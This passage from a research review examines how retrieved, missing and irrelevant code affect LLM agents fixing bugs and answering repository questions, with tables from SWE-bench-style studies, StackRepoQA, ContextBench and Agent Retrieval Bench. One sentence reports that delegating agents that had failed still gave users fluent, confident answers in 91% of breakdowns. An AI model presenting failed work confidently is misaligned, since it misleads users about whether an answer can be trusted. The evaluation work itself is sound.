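A method could do well just by showing more code, so on each issue the three search methods could show no more tokens than the model had selected. The model's selection averaged about 13,800 tokens for GPT-5.6 and 27,100 for Claude, while the gold files averaged 12,200. The table shows the percentage of issues solved.

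| Code in the prompt | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold files | 49.3 | 46.3 |
| Files chosen by the model | 43.7 | 46.7 |
| Files ranked by BM25 | 34.3 | 34.0 |
| Chunks ranked by BM25 | 29.0 | 34.0 |
| Chunks ranked by an embedding model | 22.7 | 33.7 |
| None | 8.7 | 13.0 |

Both models did much better with files they had chosen themselves than with files or chunks from a search tool. The first four columns of the next table give the average share of lines in GPT-5.6's prompts that came from each kind of file. The last column gives the share of issues for which the prompt showed no file that needed editing.

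| Selection | Files to edit (%) | Other Python source (%) | Tests (%) | Non-Python files (%) | No file to edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 51.7 | 31.4 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| BM25 files | 41.8 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.2 |
| BM25 chunks | 20.9 | 34.0 | 17.2 | 28.0 | 26.2 |
| Embedding chunks | 16.5 | 25.6 | 31.6 | 26.4 | 27.5 |

In one issue, the searches returned code that resembled the bug report but was not the code to change. A user of DVC, a tool for managing data files, had reported the bug as a shell script that runs `dvc add` and `dvc diff`. The fix belongs in `dvc/repo/diff.py`, but both chunk searches filled the prompt with pieces of seven test files, and the file search returned `cli/parser.py` and `commands/diff.py`. GPT-5.6 chose the right file from the list of paths and fixed the bug.

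### How much of the loss comes from missing files

GPT-5.6 solved 49.3% of the issues with the gold files and 34.3% with the files that BM25 ranked highest, a loss of 15.0 points. A rough estimate shows how much of this loss missing files could explain. Suppose that GPT-5.6 solved the 29.2% of issues with no gold file in the prompt at the same rate as with no code, and the rest at the same rate as with the gold files. It would then have solved

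0.292 × 8.7 + 0.708 × 49.3 = 37.4%.

Missing files would account for 49.3 − 37.4 = 11.9 points, or about four-fifths of the loss. Everything else, including irrelevant code, would account for the remaining three points or so.

The estimate assumes that the issues with no gold file were of average difficulty. They may have been harder, partly because BM25 selection skipped any file too large to fit. Bugs in large files may be harder to fix even when those files are in the prompt. If GPT-5.6 could have solved 35% of these issues with the gold files and 5% with no code, missing files would explain only 0.292 × 30 = 8.8 points.

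It also assumes that the wrong files are no better or worse than no files. They might help the model infer how the missing code works, or lead it to edit the wrong place.

The assumption that all the other prompts contained every gold file is definitely false. On average, the BM25 selection contained 49.8% of an issue's gold files. Since 29.2% of the prompts had none, the others must have averaged about 70%. Some of the remaining three points therefore also come from missing files. If success rose in proportion to the share of gold files in the prompt, GPT-5.6 would have solved only

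0.498 × 49.3 + 0.502 × 8.7 = 28.9%,

which is less than it actually solved. That assumption is too pessimistic, because a developer's fix may also edit a changelog or a documentation page that the tests don't need. But it means that these figures are compatible with no harm from irrelevant files at all.

The three-point gap could also be due to chance. If the two selections gave different results on 20% of the issues, the standard error of the gap would be √60 / 300, or 2.6 points. For the files that GPT-5.6 chose itself, the same calculation predicts 47.9% and leaves 4.2 points unexplained, even though those prompts contained a smaller share of other code.

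The estimate fails for chunks. It predicts that GPT-5.6 would solve 38.7% of the issues with BM25 chunks, but the model solved 29.0%. A chunk from the right file may not contain the lines that need to change, so the difference can't be attributed to distraction. The BM25 chunks came from 58.3% of the gold files, compared with 49.8% for the whole-file selection, yet GPT-5.6 solved fewer issues with the chunks.

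The prompt can also leave out code that the search found. In code completion tasks, *VITAL-RAG* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top five results included the needed code 64.2% of the time, but a prompt limited to 4,096 tokens contained all of it only 39.6% of the time.

### Unneeded files alongside the right ones

The controlled tests in *Skip the Compressor* alter the text of the code rather than add irrelevant files to the gold files, because the paper mainly studies tools that shorten prompts by deleting parts of them. When Yang and colleagues deleted a fifth of the tokens in every line of the model-chosen selection, GPT-5.6's success rate fell from 43.7% to 34.0%. The share of its patches that could be applied fell from 98.0% to 78.7%, since a patch has to quote the existing lines exactly. Altering the text can therefore lower the success rate as much as leaving out code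 or adding irrelevant code.

The closest comparison to a noisy-oracle test uses the model's own list of files to edit, either in full or cut to the highest-ranked ones. GPT-5.6's full list averaged 3.4 files and its short list 1.7. The extra files lowered average precision from 70% to 37% and raised recall only from 61% to 65%, so most of them were unnecessary. GPT-5.6 still solved more issues with the full list (46.3%) than with the short one (42.7%), while Claude solved fewer (43.0% against 48.3%).

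Neither difference is reliable, because they amount to only 11 and 16 issues, and repeating a test with identical prompts changed between 8.7% and 18.9% of the results. More than half of Claude's loss came from patches that could not be applied, which suggests that the longer prompts caused more formatting errors.

A regression on GPT-5.6's results gives a better estimate of the average effect. It compares different prompts for the same issue and separates the effects of gold files, altered lines and length. Including all of the gold files rather than none raised the chance of success by about 27 percentage points. Doubling the prompt's length lowered it by about two (0.030 × ln 2). Most of the additional length was code that the fix didn't edit, so this result is consistent with irrelevant code being slightly harmful. But the regression is observational, and length itself may do harm.

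Results from the prompts that showed every line the developers changed support the same conclusion. SweRank, a search tool trained to find the functions responsible for an issue, produced such prompts for 39% of the issues. GPT-5.6 solved 56% of those issues, even though SweRank's prompts contained code from about 12 files on average and only a sixth of the files needed editing. Given only the gold files, GPT-5.6 solved 49.3% of all 300 issues. This comparison somewhat favors SweRank, because fixes that fit inside a few functions are probably easier.

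A small average loss can still include serious harm in a few cases, as it did in code completion. Sam-Bodden's comparison of whole gold files with shortened ones was too small to settle the question for bug fixes. Adding the BM25 files to the gold files for these 300 issues would measure the distraction loss directly and require only one more patch per issue.

### Retrieval for developers' questions

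There is less evidence about question answering. Alebachew and colleagues built StackRepoQA from 1,318 Stack Overflow questions, which they matched to 134 Java projects by searching for each project's name. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 482 of the questions, first without code and then with agents that searched the project's files and a graph of how its classes and methods connect.

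The reported accuracies of about 58% without retrieval and 64% at best seem to be average marks, because they match the 5.88 and 6.45 out of ten that Claude gave its own answers. An average mark of 5.88 doesn't mean that 58% of the answers were correct. GPT-4o gave the same answers 7.21 and 7.45, so the size of the improvement also depends on the judge.

Alebachew and colleagues also write that performance fell notably when they added irrelevant context. The data come from 249 questions that were matched to a project by name but had nothing to do with it. A developer identified these questions by hand. The table gives the average marks for related and unrelated questions.

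| Answers from | Questions | Claude's marks, no code | Claude's marks, retrieval | GPT-4o's marks, no code | GPT-4o's marks, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Related | 5.88 | 6.45 | 7.21 | 7.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Unrelated | 6.97 | 6.18 | 7.99 | 6.22 |
| GPT-4o | Related | 6.77 | 4.78 | 7.08 | 5.61 |
| GPT-4o | Unrelated | 6.96 | 3.85 | 7.13 | 4.49 |

Searching the wrong project lowered both models' marks. But these prompts contained no gold code, so the result shows what happens when a search can't find anything useful, not whether irrelevant code makes a model miss an answer it could have read from the prompt. GPT-4o's marks also fell by 1.5 to 2.0 points on related questions, so part of its loss probably comes from the system of agents rather than from irrelevant code.

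With retrieval, Claude's average score rose from 6.59 to 7.00 on questions posted before the end of its training data, but only from 5.44 to 5.68 on later ones. Claude could not have memorised the answers to the later questions, so it should have needed retrieval more for them. Perhaps the searches seldom found the code that these questions required. StackRepoQA has no labels for the required code, so there is no way to check.

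### Agents that search step by step

Assistants such as Claude Code and Codex search repeatedly. If they don't find the needed code, they can try other search terms or follow a call to its definition, but everything they read stays in their context unless something removes it. Which irrelevant code the context contains therefore depends on the model's choices, which a fixed prompt can't reproduce.

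Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared two agent designs on the 720 questions of the other SWE-QA benchmark, which has written answers. One agent searched an index of chunks and could open files. The other delegated the search to a second agent, which searched the files with text-matching commands and returned a summary. Delegation is meant to keep irrelevant code out of the first agent's context. Across four models, the agent with the index answered 65.2% of the questions correctly and the delegating agent 46.2%.

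They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify the cause of every clear failure using the record of the run and checked 400 of the labels by hand. The table shows the percentages for each design.

| Cause of failure | Index search | Delegated search |
|---|---|---|
| Never found the right code | 53.6 | 24.4 |
| Answered after reading little or nothing | 18.1 | 6.0 |
| Read the right code but misinterpreted it | 17.1 | 5.4 |
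| Tools returned errors | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Went round in circles or stalled | 2.9 | 13.5 |
| Breakdown between the two agents | 0.0 | 41.8 |

A noisy-oracle test resembles only the failures in the third row, where the agent misinterpreted the right code. With index search, these made up 108 of 2,880 answers (3.8%). Another 338 answers (11.7%) failed because the agent never found the right code. Agents that misinterpreted the right code had read about four times as many files as those that never found it. Irrelevant code may have confused them, but harder questions would also lead an agent to read more.

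Irrelevant code may also have caused some failures in the other rows. In the invented accounting program, an agent that finds the old `parse_date` function first may answer from it and stop searching. The classification would probably record this as missing code or too little reading, even though a distractor caused it. A noisy-oracle test can't detect this kind of distraction, because the model does no searching. The classification also leaves out the 12.9% of index-search answers that were only partly correct.

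The two designs used different search tools, so the poor result for delegation doesn't show that a clean context is worthless. But the hand-off did a lot of damage, and in 91% of the breakdowns between the two agents, the user still received a fluent, confident answer. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues point out that a clean context may matter more in long sessions, which their single questions don't test.

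### Code that agents find but don't use

*ContextBench* (2026) measures how much of the code that agents collect is relevant. Developers labelled the code needed for 1,136 issues, starting from the original fix and tracing its dependencies. Before submitting a patch, the agents had to list the code they considered essential. The table gives results for four models, all run with the same simple agent on 500 of the issues. Recall and precision refer to lines of code, and the usage drop measures how much of the code found by an agent went unused in the end.

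| Model | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Usage drop | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8 | 37.4 | 0.196 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 | 60.6 | 30.1 | 0.179 | 47.2 |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4 | 48.5 | 0.435 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3 | 52.9 | 0.431 | 36.4 |

The two models that collected the most irrelevant code also solved the most issues, probably because they also collected more of the needed code. They may simply be better models, so comparing agents that use the same model is more informative. With GPT-5, an agent called Prometheus solved 51.2% of the issues with a precision of only 19.5%, while the simple agent solved 47.2% with a precision of 30.1%. Their recall was nearly the same. Lower precision evidently didn't prevent Prometheus from doing well, although the two agents differ in many other ways.

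The usage drop is closest to what a noisy-oracle test measures, because the agent had the gold code in its context and still didn't use it. *ContextBench* attributes some failed fixes to this drop but doesn't establish that irrelevant code caused it, since an agent may also misjudge what matters or lose track of something it read many steps earlier. Replaying a run with the irrelevant files removed from its history could test this by showing whether the agent then uses the gold code.

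A small experiment in *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) shows that irrelevant code can also make an agent do more work. GPT-5.5 had to find the relevant files for 45 tasks, starting with different sets of files. With no starting files, it made 3.7 tool calls on average, and the files it submitted scored 0.32 on F1, which combines precision and recall. With random irrelevant files it scored 0.34 but made 8.5 calls. With the gold files it scored 0.63 and made 4.2 calls. A test that measures only accuracy would miss the extra calls, because the irrelevant files did not lower the average F1. Each task was run only once per condition, so the small difference in F1 between no files and irrelevant files means little.

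Agents that search step by step can still miss the code they need. In a larger set of 287 tasks, Qin and Xie found that agents opened none of the gold files in 27% to 35% of cases, depending on the model.

### When the repository has no answer

Sometimes the needed code isn't in the repository. *Agent Retrieval Bench* includes 50 issues that the project's maintainers traced to another library, an outside service or a mistake by the user. The right response is to abstain, which for a search tool means returning no files. Noisy-oracle tests can't measure the ability to abstain, because they don't penalize a model for always answering.

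Qin and Xie tested a rule that makes the tool abstain if its best match scores below a threshold. They set the threshold on some projects and applied it to others. The test combined the 50 issues, which had no gold files, with 345 tasks that did. A tool succeeded on an issue if it abstained, and on a task if its top 20 results included at least one gold file.

| Search method | Success without abstaining (%) | Success with the threshold (%) | Correct abstentions (%) | Tasks with gold files it still answered (%) |
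|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words and file names | 49.9 | 29.4 | 58.0 | 42.3 |
| Embedding model (Jina) | 48.9 | 33.4 | 94.0 | 37.7 |
| BM25 | 46.3 | 22.0 | 98.0 | 18.8 |

The rule made all three tools worse. BM25 abstained on 49 of the 50 issues with no answer, but also on four-fifths of the tasks it should have answered. Part of the problem is that Qin and Xie set the threshold by giving the 50 issues as much weight as the 345 tasks. A lower threshold would have rejected fewer good searches. But the word-matching tool's scores hardly distinguished the two groups, and it abstained on 58.0% of the issues and 57.7% of the tasks.

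Obvious mismatches are easier to detect. Qin and Xie also paired 32 issues with the wrong repository. The word-matching tool abstained on all 32 but on only 34% of the 50 real cases, and its overall success rose from 46.1% to 49.6% when the mismatched pairs were included. An evaluation that relied on mismatched repositories would therefore have made the rule look useful.

These results are for search tools. A language model that reads the retrieved code has much more information than a similarity score. In the accounting example, the top three chunks don't include the import code. A careful assistant would notice that the result depends on whether the import passes `strict=False`, and would either search for the call or say it can't tell.

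SWE-QA could test this by adding a version of each prompt that contains the distractors but not the gold chunks, with a fifth option stating that the code shown is not enough to answer the question. The noisy-oracle version would need the same option, so that a model couldn't score well by always choosing it. The test would also have to exclude questions whose distractors contain the answer, and include an instruction to rely only on the code shown, not on memory.
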